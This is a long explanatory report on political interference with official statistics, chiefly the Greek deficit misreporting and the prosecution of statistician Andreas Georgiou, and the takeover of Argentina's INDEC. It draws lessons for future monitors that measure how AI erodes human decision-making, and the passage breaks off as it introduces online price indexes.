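# Political interference with statistical agencies and what it implies for AI monitors

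## What independence means for a statistical agency, and what an AI monitor would do

Official statistics are figures that a public body produces under law and that governments, markets and courts rely on, such as the inflation rate, the unemployment rate and the government deficit. Pensions and some government bonds pay out according to measured inflation, and voters and lenders judge a government by its numbers, so an unfavourable figure can cost a government money or drive it from office. Some governments have falsified figures. Others have dismissed or prosecuted statisticians, or rewritten the rules that kept politicians from interfering. The main defence is professional independence, the rule that statisticians alone decide the methods, content and timing of what they publish.

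An AI monitor is any organization that measures and publishes how artificial intelligence (AI) affects society. This report focuses on measuring how much people still decide. A few research projects already do part of this work. Their findings concern governments and AI companies, which also hold much of the data and money that a monitor needs. National statistical offices have similarly depended for decades on the governments they report on, and their record is the best available evidence of what goes wrong.

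### How an office makes a figure

The *Generic Statistical Business Process Model Version 5.2* (2025), a standard description from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), divides the production of statistics into eight phases. An office specifies what users need, designs the methods, builds its tools, collects data, processes and analyses them, releases the results and evaluates the process. In practice, offices sometimes return to earlier phases or skip some. For example, a monthly survey does not need a new questionnaire every month.

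The consumer price index (CPI), for example, measures inflation as a weighted average of price changes for a fixed basket of goods and services. At the design stage, the office chooses the products, the shops and the weights, which reflect how households spend their money. It then gathers prices from its own collectors, ministries' administrative records and private companies' data. Staff check the entries, fill gaps by agreed rules and compute the average. If *w* is an item's share of spending and *r* is its price rise, inflation is the sum of *w* × *r* over all items.

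Suppose food takes 30 percent of spending and rises by 20 percent, rent takes 40 percent and rises by 8 percent, and everything else rises by 5 percent. Inflation is then 6 + 3.2 + 1.5, or 10.7 percent. If someone replaces the surveyed food prices with an official list on which food rose by only 10 percent, the same formula gives 7.7 percent. A reader who checks only the calculation will find nothing wrong.

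The office publishes the result on a date from its release calendar, a list of publication dates announced in advance so that outsiders can see a delay. It may later publish a revision, a planned correction of the earlier estimate based on fuller data. It may also recalculate a whole series because it has adopted a different method. Both are ordinary practice, and a large correction is not in itself a sign of interference.

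Interference can enter almost anywhere along this chain. Rahman (2020), in *Overview of corruption in the production of statistics*, a review for Transparency International, notes that violations take different forms at different stages, from data collection to publication. The cases fit well into six routes of interference, or points at which an outsider can distort a figure. Control over appointments and money affects the office before anyone collects price data.

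- Appointment and dismissal: Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, fired the country's statistics chief in 2022 after a report of high inflation, according to Developing Economics' *the data war comes home* (2025).
- Money and staff: the statistical agencies of the United States lost staff in 2025 and 2026, and an office with fewer people can collect and check less.
- Source data: Argentina's statistics institute stopped surveying hotels directly and took its figures from a tourism secretariat under government control, as Aragão and Linsi (2022), in *Many shades of wrong*, recount.
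- Methods and definitions: the same institute switched to a type of health insurance whose price varied less.
- Release: autocracies report more of their data as missing than democracies do, a finding by Hollyer and colleagues that Aragão and Linsi cite, though weak administration may explain some of the gaps.
- Attacks on the producer: Argentina fined former staff of the institute who published inflation indexes of their own, according to the commentary site behind Liberal Currents' *Can We Trust Government Statistics Under Trump?*

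One kind of interference often makes another possible. The changes to Argentina's hotel and insurance data came only after the government had forced out the director of the price index and replaced her with a loyalist.

### The rules that keep outsiders out

The most widely accepted standard is the UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014), a set of ten principles that the UN Statistical Commission first adopted in 1994. Agencies are to choose their methods on strictly professional grounds and their sources based on quality, timeliness, cost and the burden on respondents. They must explain their sources and methods, and they may comment publicly when someone misuses a statistic. They must keep data about individual people and firms confidential and use them only for statistics. Governments must publish the laws that govern the statistical system. The other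 principles cover impartial access, coordination and international cooperation.

Confidentiality protects statistics from interference, as well as protecting privacy. When an Argentine official demanded the addresses of the shops where the statistical institute collected prices, its technicians could cite the law and refuse. With the addresses, he could have pressured the shopkeepers.

The UN list has large gaps when compared with the six routes. It covers methods and source data well but doesn't address who may dismiss the head of an agency, who sets the budget or who picks the day of publication. Under the preamble, legal and institutional frameworks have to guarantee the principles. This leaves the guarantee to each government, and a General Assembly resolution of this kind cannot compel a government to provide it.

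European rules go further. The European Statistics Code of Practice dates from 2005. Its 16 principles cover the institutional environment, the production process and the output, according to *European Statistics Code of Practice* (2025), an account of the Code's twentieth anniversary by Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. The Code's central rule gives the head of a statistical office sole responsibility for deciding on methods, standards and procedures, and on the content and timing of releases. This excludes the minister from those decisions. A criminal case in Greece concerned whether it also excludes the office's own board.

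The European Parliament and Council's *Amending Regulation (EC) No 223/2009 on European statistics* (2015) turned that rule into binding law for the heads of national offices and for Eurostat's director-general. They may "neither seek nor take instructions from any government" or any other body. National heads also run their offices' internal affairs, carry out their budgets and publish an annual report. Member states must recruit them openly and on professional criteria alone. A member state may set up a separate national body to watch over the statisticians' independence.

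The regulation is weaker on dismissal and money. The reasons for removing a head "shall not compromise professional independence", but the text doesn't list which reasons are permitted. A rule of removal for cause, which allows dismissal only for stated reasons such as misconduct, would be stricter. The preamble calls adequate resources a necessary condition of independence, but the article on heads of offices only lets them comment on their budget and does not entitle them to any particular sum. That article also does not protect statisticians from prosecution. Statistics Poland's *Amendment of Regulation (EC) No 223/2009 on European statistics* (2026) records a second amendment in November 2024, and the Code is due for revision. Eurostat and its partners discussed at the anniversary event how the Code might take account of AI.

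Politicians still have a legitimate role in statistics under these rules. Legislators decide which statistics the public pays for, and statisticians are expected under the regulation to respond to policy needs, so a minister can properly ask for a new series on rents. The rules protect the office's decisions about how to measure, what to then publish and when. They don't prevent a government from avoiding an unwelcome figure by never commissioning it.

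### Falsification and defensible choices

Interference is harder to police when a statistic has no single correct value, and Aragão and Linsi argue that this is true of most statistics. International manuals deliberately allow several methods because countries differ in their economies and their records. In an extreme example they cite, estimates of the value of foreign investors' stakes in unlisted Danish companies ranged from 22 to 156 percent of GDP, depending on which accepted method the researchers used.

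Aragão and Linsi therefore follow Kenneth Prewitt, a former director of the US Census Bureau, in defining interference as an attempt to gain partisan or regional advantage by shaping a statistic against the judgement of a nonpartisan agency. The test is whose judgement prevailed, so a figure can fail it even when it falls within the range that the manuals allow. They distinguish four types of interference, based on their study of Greece, Argentina and Brazil.

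| Type of manipulation | Do experts broadly know the number? | What politicians do | Where it is likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright manipulation | Yes | Force out a figure that no legitimate method supports | Offices with very little independence |
| Guesstimating | No | Press statisticians towards a convenient guess | Offices with poor data and little independence |
| Use of methodology space | Yes | Press for whichever accepted method flatters them | Capable offices with fairly little independence |
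| Indirect means | Yes | Change what goes into the figure and leave the calculation alone | Capable and independent offices |

Indirect interference does not require statisticians' cooperation. For example, if a treasury delays a payment from December to January, the year's cash deficit shrinks, and the statistical office correctly reports the smaller number.

Outright manipulation, the type most people have in mind, was rare in the three countries. Because the sample includes only governments that were caught, it cannot show how common any type is in general. But outright manipulation should be the easiest type to catch, so if it is rare even among famous scandals, the subtler types deserve more attention.

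Falsification and selective choice call for different evidence. A number may have been falsified if an outside statistician with the source data and the stated method cannot reproduce it. A claim of selective choice is about motive, since the number itself is defensible. The useful evidence is a record of who proposed the change, whether the office announced it beforehand, and whether it kept publishing the old series alongside the new one. Without such evidence, the claim is unsupported. Delay is a separate matter, because a late figure may still be accurate when it is published.

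Some cases move from one category to the other. Argentina's institute eventually left out every price that had risen by more than 15 percent and filled the gaps mostly with prices agreed between the government and trade associations. This resembled a statistical method, but it could not measure inflation because it discarded the largest price increases. Prewitt's definition also becomes hard to apply at that point, because an agency may raise no objection once the government has replaced the people in charge. The nonpartisan judgement then has to come from former staff, provincial offices or foreign statisticians.

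### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. These institutions serve human interests at present because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because they depend on people to run. A firm needs workers, a state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and any of these people can refuse to cooperate. That dependence keeps institutions roughly in line with what people want even where no written rule requires it, an effect the paper calls implicit alignment.

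As AI takes over the work, firms and states depend less on people, even if no one intends this. A firm or state that keeps people in roles where machines are cheaper and faster falls behind its competitors, so each replacement looks sensible to whoever makes it. Votes and consumer choices also lose influence, because part of that influence comes from firms and states needing voters and customers. Losses in one area then spread to others, because economic power brings political influence and both shape the culture in which people form their wishes. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in a permanent loss of human influence, which they class as an existential risk.

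*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the thesis, criticising the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh. In its reading, such accounts assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose ground. Delegation alone is not necessarily a loss, since, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes, people routinely delegate while keeping the ability to change objectives, rules and authority. Permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of influence and the lack of any realistic way to regain it. A monitor that counted only how many tasks AI performs would not show whether people could regain influence.

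### What a monitor would report

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the share of widely consumed content that humans made. A monitor would publish such estimates at regular intervals, along with its methods, much as a statistical office publishes the CPI.

The fraction of corporate decisions made by AI would depend heavily on definitions. If a manager approves an AI system's proposal within ten seconds, the company can truthfully report that a person made the decision. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, based on whether that person had the time, information, incentives and engagement needed to contest the output. Under that standard, the same approval might count as the machine's decision. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which covers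 the automation of AI research, suggests surveys on how much oversight people exercise when AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. Such surveys would require access to people inside the companies, which the companies control.

A monitor can take other measurements without anyone's permission. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) reports a pilot study that ran a commercial detector of AI-written text over public documents from ten government-related sources, some of them Chinese. The signal was close to zero in 2021, but by 2026 four of the ten sources had statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing. A ministry cannot easily block this measurement without ceasing to publish. However, the result is evidence only that AI helped with the wording, and officials may still have made every decision behind the documents.

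Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research organisation RAND, note that no widely accepted metrics exist for the erosion of human decision-making. This leaves an AI monitor more exposed to pressure than an office that measures prices. Pressure can lead to convenient guesses when experts do not broadly know the number. A hostile government or company can also attack any choice of method as arbitrary, sometimes with good reason, if no manual has settled it.

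Governments would have several reasons to dislike an AI monitor's findings. A report that officials mostly approve machine output without scrutiny would undercut the claim that accountable people govern. The opposition could use it, as could anyone challenging a decision in court. A rising figure would also be an argument for slowing AI adoption, when ministers may be counting on AI for growth or military strength.

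Much of what AI companies sell is delegation. A finding that customers have lost the practical ability to overrule a product invites regulation and lawsuits, and the underlying data may expose trade secrets. Companies could also object in good faith. *The social consequences of AI delegation* acknowledges that AI advice can improve poor decisions and bring expertise to people who could not otherwise afford it, so a high share of AI decisions is not bad in every field. Some secrecy may also be justified. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* allows that certain sensitive metrics might go only to a limited group, such as key government decision makers. The public would then depend on those officials to disclose a figure that may embarrass them.

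Pressure on the monitor would probably grow with its importance. Aragão and Linsi review research in which signs of manipulation cluster around elections, financial trouble and targets imposed from outside, such as the EU's limits on deficits. Today almost nothing happens to a government or a company when an estimate of human influence falls. If a law set a minimum share of decisions that people must make, whoever had to meet it would have a direct interest in how the monitor counts those decisions.

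## Greece: false deficit figures and the prosecution of the statistician who corrected them

Greek governments had an interest in reporting a low deficit, the amount by which a government's spending exceeds its revenue in a year. The EU treaties require member states to avoid excessive deficits, and a protocol sets the limit at 3 percent of GDP. To adopt the euro, a country had to meet that limit and other conditions. Greece joined in January 2001 based on its accounts for 1999. Membership made borrowing cheaper, and a later deficit above 3 percent could lead to EU supervision and, as a last resort, fines.

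### The figures and their corrections

Greece reported deficits within the 3 percent limit when it joined the euro and for the next few years. Later corrections put those deficits above the limit.

| Year of the deficit | Earlier figure (percent of GDP) | Later figures (percent of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1.8 | 3.4 (November 2004) |
| 2003 | 1.7 (March 2004) | 4.6 (September 2004) |
| 2008 | 5.0 (April 2009) | 7.7 (October 2009), 9.4 (November 2010) |
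| 2009 | 3.7, a plan (spring 2009) | 12.5, a plan (October 2009); 13.6 (April 2010); 15.4 (November 2010) |

The 2004 corrections came after the conservative New Democracy party won the March election and reviewed the accounts of its socialist predecessors. Eurostat then examined the earlier years and found misreporting on 11 issues. The corrected figures put Greece's deficit above 3 percent of GDP in the year that had qualified it for the euro.

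Costas Simitis, the socialist prime minister who had led Greece into the euro, rejected the accusation. He objected mainly to a change in how arms purchases were recorded. His government had counted them when the weapons were delivered, while its successor counted them when Greece paid, which moved spending into his years in office. He had a point, since Eurostat chose delivery as the general rule in 2006. But arms purchases explain only part of the gap, because Greece had also overstated the surpluses of its social security funds and left out some interest payments.

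The next large correction came with another change of government. Greece sent Eurostat one set of figures on 2 October 2009, the socialists then won an election, and Greece sent a different set on 21 October. The later set put the 2008 deficit at 7.7 percent of GDP, up from the 5.0 percent Eurostat had accepted in April. EU finance ministers demanded an explanation, and the European Commission provided it in January 2010 in its *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010), which describes corrections of this size to past years as extremely rare in other member states.

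The increase in the 2009 deficit figure from 3.7 to 12.5 percent is weaker evidence of manipulation, because both were planned figures for a year that had not ended. The Commission attributed the increase to the economic crisis, overspending in an election year and accounting decisions, and its inquiry did not cover planned figures. Greece first reported an actual deficit for 2009 in April 2010, at 13.6 percent. The figure rose to 15.4 percent that November under a new head of statistics, who faced criminal charges as a result.

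### How spending left the accounts

The EU's measure of the deficit combines central government, local authorities and social security funds. Spending generally counts when a public body incurs it, even if the body pays later. Proceeds from selling shares in a state company do not count as revenue, because the government has only exchanged one asset for another.

Greece's General Accounting Office kept the state's books and supplied the working balance, which is receipts minus spending in the state budget. The national statistical service then made the adjustments required by the European definition of the deficit and sent the result to Eurostat twice a year. Any of these adjustments could leave out spending, and the European Commission's *Annex 1* (2010) goes through them item by item.

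One item was a payment of 710 million euros in 2008 to a social security fund that the electricity company DEH had set up. The Greek authorities said they had previously left such payments out because privatisation receipts financed them. In 2008 those receipts came to only 500 million euros, so the ordinary budget supplied the other 210 million. Eurostat replied that the whole payment was expenditure, however it was financed.

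Payments between public bodies offered another way to reduce the reported deficit. Such a payment should raise the payer's deficit and lower the recipient's by the same amount, leaving the combined deficit unchanged. In 2003 and 2004, however, state transfers to DEKA, a state holding company, appeared in DEKA's revenue but not in the state's working balance. The reported combined deficit was therefore too low by the amount of the transfers.

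In 2008 the government also closed some accounts outside the budget and moved the 300 million euros left in them into the budget as revenue. The state already had this money, so under European rules it could not reduce the deficit. The correction of October 2009 removed it from revenue.

The problem with hospital debts was when they were recorded. Under European rules, a public hospital's purchase of medicines adds to the deficit on delivery, but a cash budget doesn't include it until the hospital pays, which may be years later. In January 2010 the Commission still had unanswered questions, including about hospital arrears, and it warned that the answers might raise the 2008 deficit further.

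Swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments, had more effect on the reported debt. In 2001 Greece swapped foreign-currency debt with the bank Goldman Sachs at exchange rates that differed from market rates. This made the debt look more than 2 billion euros smaller, and Greece paid back the difference over the following years, much like a loan. Greek ministers later defended the deal as legal at the time.

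No single item accounts for the correction of October 2009. The payment to the electricity company's fund, the closed accounts and another 192 million euros from other treasury accounts total about 1.2 billion euros. Greek GDP was around 240 billion euros, so these items explain roughly 0.5 percentage points of the 2.7-point correction.

### Weak methods and withheld information

The Commission distinguished between weak statistical methods and failures of the institutions around them. The treasury accounts are mainly an example of weak methods. State money ran through thousands of accounts outside the budget. Only some of it affected the deficit, and in 2008 the General Accounting Office could not say exactly what each group of accounts contained. Eurostat proposed, and Greece adopted, a stopgap that counted half of the unexplained balances towards the deficit until someone had sorted them.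 The 192 million euros came from finishing that job, so the earlier figure could have been wrong without anyone lying.

The closed accounts are harder to excuse. The General Accounting Office told Eurostat's visitors that it had known about the 300 million euros in April 2009. Its senior staff had apparently not told the statistical service, so the service could not make the correction. Of the six routes, this was interference with source data, and a review of the statisticians' methods would not have revealed it. The motive is less clear. The office closed some accounts every year, and the Greek figures had never included the adjustment, so habit may explain part of the omission.

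Political influence also pushed the deficit up. The new government had a reason to prefer a high figure for 2008, since it could blame the deficit on its predecessor. It told the General Accounting Office to hurry the work on the treasury accounts. On 10 October the office expected to need until the end of the year, but it finished before 21 October.

Eurostat objected more strongly to the new treatment of the 710 million euros. It argued that a government could not decide in October 2009 to change how the accounts recorded a payment from 2008. The Greek offices then contradicted each other about what the earlier figures had contained. According to one table from the General Accounting Office, the figures of 2 October already included 500 million of the 710 million, in which case the correction should have been only 210 million. This was also interference by Prewitt's test of whose judgement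 prevailed, even though the total moved in the right direction.

The Commission found that officials throughout the system passed figures to each other by telephone, sometimes with no written record, and that it was often unclear who was responsible for a number. The statistical service was not independent of the finance ministry. The Commission listed incorrect data among the "severe irregularities" in the reports of both April and October 2009, and concluded that the arrangements left the figures open to political pressure and electoral cycles.

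### Why Eurostat's visits did not stop it

Eurostat had doubted the Greek figures for years. From 2004 it made 10 visits to Greece to examine the deficit data and published five formal reservations about them. When it published Greek figures without a reservation, this was very often because it had stepped in beforehand to have mistakes corrected.

Eurostat could check whether the Greek statistical service applied the rules and whether its totals looked plausible, but it had no power to audit. The Commission described Eurostat's control over the data that other bodies supplied to the service as "almost nil". The rules assumed that member states would cooperate in good faith and made no provision for deliberate misreporting.

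The Commission had sought stronger powers after the 2004 affair, but member states rejected them in 2005. Instead, they agreed to a self-regulatory European Statistics Code of Practice and an advisory board that began work only in March 2009. The reporting timetable was another weakness. Greece sent its second set of figures on 21 October 2009, the day before Eurostat was due to publish, so Eurostat had no time to analyse them in detail and could only attach another reservation.

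Member states gave way once the debt crisis began. Council Regulation 679/2010, adopted in July 2010, lets Eurostat make more thorough visits where it has identified significant risks or problems with a country's data. On these visits it can inspect the accounts of public bodies at every level of government, including the detailed records behind them. A 2011 regulation added fines of up to 0.2 percent of GDP for euro countries that misrepresent their deficit or debt, intentionally or through serious negligence. The Council imposed the first fine in 2015, when it fined Spain 18.93 million euros over health spending that the region of Valencia had failed to report properly.

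The fine falls on the state, and so on taxpayers, rather than on the official who hid the bill. Access to the records matters more than the fine, because an inspector who can examine the accounts does not need a bookkeeper to disclose a missing 300 million euros. An AI monitor that had to rely on companies' own summaries would be in Eurostat's position before 2010, able to question a total but not to examine the records behind it.

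### The first-digit test

Outsiders with no access to the accounts can still look for signs of invented numbers. A common test uses Benford's law, a regularity in first digits. It holds for many collections of numbers that range from very small to very large, such as the populations of towns. In such a collection, the share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is

P(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

The formula gives about 30.1 percent for the digit 1, 17.6 percent for 2 and 4.6 percent for 9. Steady growth is one reason for the pattern. A budget item has to double to get from 1 million to 2 million euros, so it begins with a 1 for a long time. To get from 9 million to 10 million, it has to grow by only a ninth. People who make up numbers tend to use high first digits too often.

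To measure the deviation, an auditor squares the difference between the observed and expected counts for each digit and divides the result by the expected count. The sum over all nine digits is the test statistic. Among 150 numbers, for example, about 45 should begin with a 1. If only 30 do, that digit adds (30 − 45)² / 45, or 5, to the sum. For independent numbers that follow Benford's law, the sum exceeds 15.5 only about one time in twenty.

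In *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (2011), Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues applied a Benford test to data relevant to the deficit rules that EU member states had reported to Eurostat. Greece's data deviated more from Benford's law than those of any other euro country. This fits the Commission's findings, but the paper appeared after the scandal had already been uncovered.

Honest government data may not follow Benford's law, so a deviation from it does not prove fraud. Some items stay within a narrow range for years, so their first digit hardly changes. Others are sums of other items, so the numbers are not independent. A change of classification can also shift many digits at once. And when countries are ranked by deviation, one will come first even if none of them falsified its data.

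The test can also miss manipulation. An official who withholds a genuine item, or a hospital that does not pay its suppliers, changes the total without inventing any digits. Several of the Greek problems were of this type. The test is therefore more useful for deciding whose accounts to inspect than who is guilty.

### The charge of inflating the deficit

In 2010 Greece replaced its discredited statistical service with a new, formally independent agency, the Hellenic Statistical Authority (ELSTAT). Andreas Georgiou, a Greek economist who had made his career at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, became its president that August. International pressure led to his appointment, according to the Greek news site bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026). In November he sent Eurostat corrected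 figures for 2006 to 2009, which put the 2009 deficit at 15.4 percent of GDP.

According to Greek Reporter, the case against him began with former members of ELSTAT's board, including Zoi Georganta. They accused him of overstating the 2009 deficit to help the government of the day bring Greece under the bailout agreements. Georganta also argued that ELSTAT had moved several loss-making public companies into the government's accounts without proper study. The accusation was easy to believe in Greece because the new head of statistics had come from the IMF, one of the bailout lenders, and its loans came with deep cuts to wages and pensions.

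Eurostat based its reply on the European accounting manual of the time, which placed a public company in the government sector if its sales covered less than half of its production costs. Eurostat published the November 2010 figures without a reservation. Greek Reporter noted in 2018 that the court file contained a Eurostat document confirming that the data met its requirements. Margaritis Schinas, a spokesman for the Commission, declined to comment on court cases but added, according to the Greek newspaper Proto Thema, that the Commission had clearly stated its view of the reliability of ELSTAT's data for 2010 to 2015.

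Eurostat had some stake in the dispute because it is part of the Commission, which helped negotiate the terms of the loans. The dates are better evidence against the accusation. Greece accepted its first bailout in May 2010, three months before Georgiou took office. By then the official deficit for 2009 was already 13.6 percent of GDP, more than four times the EU limit. Georgiou's correction added 1.8 percentage points, which could not have caused the first bailout but could have strengthened the case for further cuts.

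Greek governments also kept using his figures, as the International Statistical Institute pointed out (ISI 2023). One of them had won the 2015 election on a promise to end austerity. If it had believed the deficit figure was false, it would have had both a motive and the means to seek a correction.

The accusation was nevertheless before the courts for years. In 2015 a council of appeal judges, which in Greece can decide whether a serious charge goes to trial, dropped the charges over the figures. Xeni Dimitriou, then a deputy prosecutor at the Supreme Court, challenged the decision. The court partly revoked it in August 2016, according to Greek Reporter, and sent the matter back.

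On 26 May 2017 the council cleared Georgiou and two ELSTAT colleagues again. Greek Reporter wrote that only one member voted for a trial. The Supreme Court announced on 14 May 2018 that it would annul that decision too. The American Statistical Association (2018) called this an injustice to Georgiou and to Greece. The council cleared him a third time on 28 February 2019, although the prosecutor had recommended that he stand trial on felony charges.

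The claim that the figures were false therefore never reached a full trial. About 80 former heads of national and international statistical agencies signed a statement of concern about the Supreme Court's decisions. The International Association for Official Statistics (2023), which published the statement, called it unprecedented and noted that reviewers had repeatedly validated the figures and the method.

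### The slander case

Georgiou also faced a slander suit from the former director of national accounts at the statistical office, according to the economist Miranda Xafa in *The Georgiou case is still ongoing*. Xafa has campaigned on Georgiou's behalf and sees political interests behind the suit. The case concerns a public statement he made as head of ELSTAT defending the validated deficit and debt figures, according to the American Statistical Association's *Open letter from the American Statistical Society on Andreas Georgiou's legal ordeal*.

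A criminal court convicted Georgiou of "simple slander" in 2016 and gave him a suspended sentence of one year. The American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece's Georgiou* (2021) explains that this offence can consist of true statements that damage someone's reputation. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2017, but the Supreme Court later annulled it on technical grounds. Georgiou also lost a parallel civil suit in 2017 and his appeal in 2021, but the Supreme Court annulled the appeal ruling in late May 2023.

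The UN permits statistical agencies to comment on misused statistics, but this protects them less where a court can punish a true comment. In 2021 the data scientist Katharina Schüller, quoted in Amstat News' *ASA, International Community Continue to Decry Georgiou Persecution*, warned that the case would affect the incentives of other Greek statisticians. No evidence shows how many of them became more cautious, but anyone who might correct a figure could see the risk of being punished for it. The American Statistical Association noted that nobody had faced slander charges for the years of attacks on Georgiou himself.

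### The conviction over a board vote

Georgiou's longest-lasting conviction was for sending the figures to Eurostat in November 2010 without first putting them to a vote of ELSTAT's board, and had nothing to do with whether they were right. Prosecutors opened an investigation in September 2011 and filed charges of violation of duty in 2013 (*Georgiou Requests Reopening of 'Violation of Duty' Case*, Amstat News). Several prosecutors and investigating judges proposed dropping the charges, without success. A court acquitted Georgiou in 2016, but he stood trial again in 2017.

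This time an appeals court convicted him on one of three counts and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. The journalist Tsiliopoulos reports in *Former ELSTAT boss found guilty* that the court found him guilty of sending the deficit data to Eurostat without informing the board. The court cleared him of failing to call board meetings as the law required, and of holding posts at the IMF and ELSTAT at the same time for six months.

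There is a reasonable case for involving a board. If one person decides the official deficit, whoever appoints that person gains a great deal of power, and a board with mixed membership could check that power. The law was also less clear in 2010, when the Code of Practice's rule of sole responsibility was still self-regulatory. The rule became binding on the heads of national offices only in 2015.

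Xafa counters in *The judicial ordeal of ELSTAT's Andreas Georgiou continues* that statistics should not be decided by vote. A majority cannot settle whether a hospital owes money to its suppliers. A board can usefully review an agency's methods and management, and its members can publish their objections. But if they can also withhold a figure, anyone who controls enough seats can delay or block an unwelcome release. In Greece, that power would have let the people disputing the deficit figure delay or block it.

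The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in June 2018. Georgiou had asked it to refer the question of what the Code meant to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law, but it did not. He then turned to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in March 2023 that Greece had violated his right to a fair trial, because the Supreme Court had given no reasons for ignoring his request. The ruling covered the fairness of the proceedings and left open whether Georgiou should have consulted the board. Xafa writes that the judges acquitted him, but they had no power to do so.

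The Greek government challenged the judgment in June 2023 and withdrew the challenge in July, as Amstat News' *Greek Government Withdraws Challenge, Removing Obstacle for Georgiou* (2023) reported. Georgiou then asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case, and it agreed. ISI (2025) welcomed the decision in August 2025.

At the hearing on 19 September 2025, a deputy prosecutor of the Supreme Court told the judges that the court that convicted Georgiou had misinterpreted the Code (Xafa, 2025, *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*). He proposed that they annul the conviction and end the prosecution without a new trial.

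The Supreme Court annulled the conviction, according to *Grecia, l'uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni*, published in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore on 14 September 2026. By then, nine years had passed since the conviction and eleven since Georgiou left office.

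## Argentina: the inflation index from 2007 to 2026

Argentina's government took over the National Institute of Statistics and Censuses (INDEC), whereas Greek officials kept some spending out of the accounts before the statisticians saw it. INDEC's inflation figures remained unreliable for almost nine years. Outsiders could measure how inaccurate they were because supermarkets post their prices publicly. A later government rebuilt the office, but in February 2026 another government stopped INDEC from introducing a new index it had already finished.

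### The takeover

In 2006 Guillermo Moreno was in charge of domestic trade under President Néstor Kirchner and negotiated price limits with companies. INDEC was outside his responsibilities. The most detailed outline of what followed is the prosecution's case against him, presented by Luciani and Ipohorski Lenkiewicz (2024) in *Alegato Causa N° 5197/2007 Manipulación de datos en el INDEC*. They argue that Moreno harassed INDEC's technical staff from outside between April and December 2006, and that from January 2007 he controlled the office from within through a new official, Beatriz Paglieri.

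Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index, was his main obstacle. She had refused to give him the addresses of the shops where INDEC collected prices, and she later testified about a warning that "Kirchner wants your head". The president then replaced her with Paglieri by Decree 100/2007. INDEC updated its estimate of each month's inflation as prices came in, and the prosecutors listed the January 2007 estimates alongside the staff changes.

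| Stage of January 2007 | Estimated rise on the previous month (percent) |
|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1.5 |
| Week 2 | 2.1 |
| Week 3, before Paglieri's arrival | 2.1 |
| Week 3, after her arrival | 1.5 |
| Week 4, after the removal of Bevacqua and her superior | 1.1 |

INDEC published an inflation figure of 1.1 percent on 5 February. Early estimates use incomplete data and can fall for innocent reasons, so the table alone is weak evidence of tampering. But the prosecutors also had testimony from INDEC's computer staff that someone had programmed caps on price increases into the system. They also compared the published index with a "pure" one calculated without the changes. Official prices rose only 3.9 percent in the first half of 2007.

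The prosecutors list about ten other people who lost their posts, from INDEC's director to price analysts. One of them, Cynthia Pok, who ran the household survey, sued over her removal and won. Replacing so many people mattered because many employees worked on the index, and a single honest analyst could have compared the raw prices with the published result.

### What the courts found

Seventeen years later, on 7 August 2024, a federal court in Buenos Aires convicted Moreno and Paglieri and gave each a three-year suspended sentence and a six-year ban from public office. Prosecutors had asked for a four-year sentence and a ten-year ban. The court acquitted two junior employees, as MercoPress's *Former CFK Trade Secretary handed down 3-yr sentence* (2024) reports.

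The court convicted Moreno of abuse of authority and destroying public records. The indictment had also included disclosing secret data and seven counts of falsifying public documents, mainly the monthly press releases on inflation, but the court did not convict him of these. Moreno's main defence was that the court had sentenced him "for abuse of authority but not for tampering with Indec statistics", and that the figures were therefore true. He also argued that he could not have abused his authority over people who did not work for him.

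Moreno is right about the offences. But the lack of a conviction for forging a press release does not establish that the number in it was correct, and the conviction for destroying records concerned INDEC's own data. INDEC has warned users since 2016 to treat its figures for 2007 to 2015 with caution, contrary to Moreno's claim that every later government had endorsed its work in those years.

An appeals court upheld Guillermo Moreno's conviction in May 2025 by two votes to one. According to the news site Cholila Online, Judge Ángela Ledesma pointed to Moreno's "marked interest" in the workings of an office he did not run. The evidence showed that INDEC's staff repeatedly had to protect confidential data from his calls and demands. He wanted to know which businesses supplied the prices and which brands the index covered, though his job did not require this information. The judges refused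 the prosecutors' request to add the offence of falsifying documents, according to La Voz's *la justicia confirmo la condena contra guillermo moreno por manipular datos*.

The conviction may still be overturned because the case took so long. *Un fallo judicial benefició a Guillermo Moreno* (Cappiello, 2026) reports that the appeals court sided with the defence in July 2026 on the time limit for prosecution. Argentina suspends that limit for everyone accused of an offence committed in public office while any of them holds a public post. According to El Eco's *Casación ordenó revisar la prescripción de la causa contra Guillermo Moreno* (2026), written by the newspaper's AI system, Judge Alejandro Slokar, who had dissented in 2025, argued that the limit should be suspended only if the post could have obstructed the prosecution. One of the acquitted employees had an administrative job at INDEC,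 and the trial court had not considered whether such a job could have obstructed it.

*Mandan a un tribunal oral a revisar si corresponde anular la condena* (Cappiello, 2026) reports that the appeals court rejected a challenge from the prosecutor in September 2026 and left the trial court to decide whether the time limit had expired. The case is also before the Supreme Court. If the time limit did expire, the conviction would be annulled without any court having found that the index was compiled honestly.

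### Prices from supermarket websites

The trial provides little evidence about the size of the error. The best estimate comes from the economist Alberto Cavallo, who began collecting prices from supermarket websites in October 2007. *Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo 2013) compares inflation in those prices with official inflation in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela up to March 2011.

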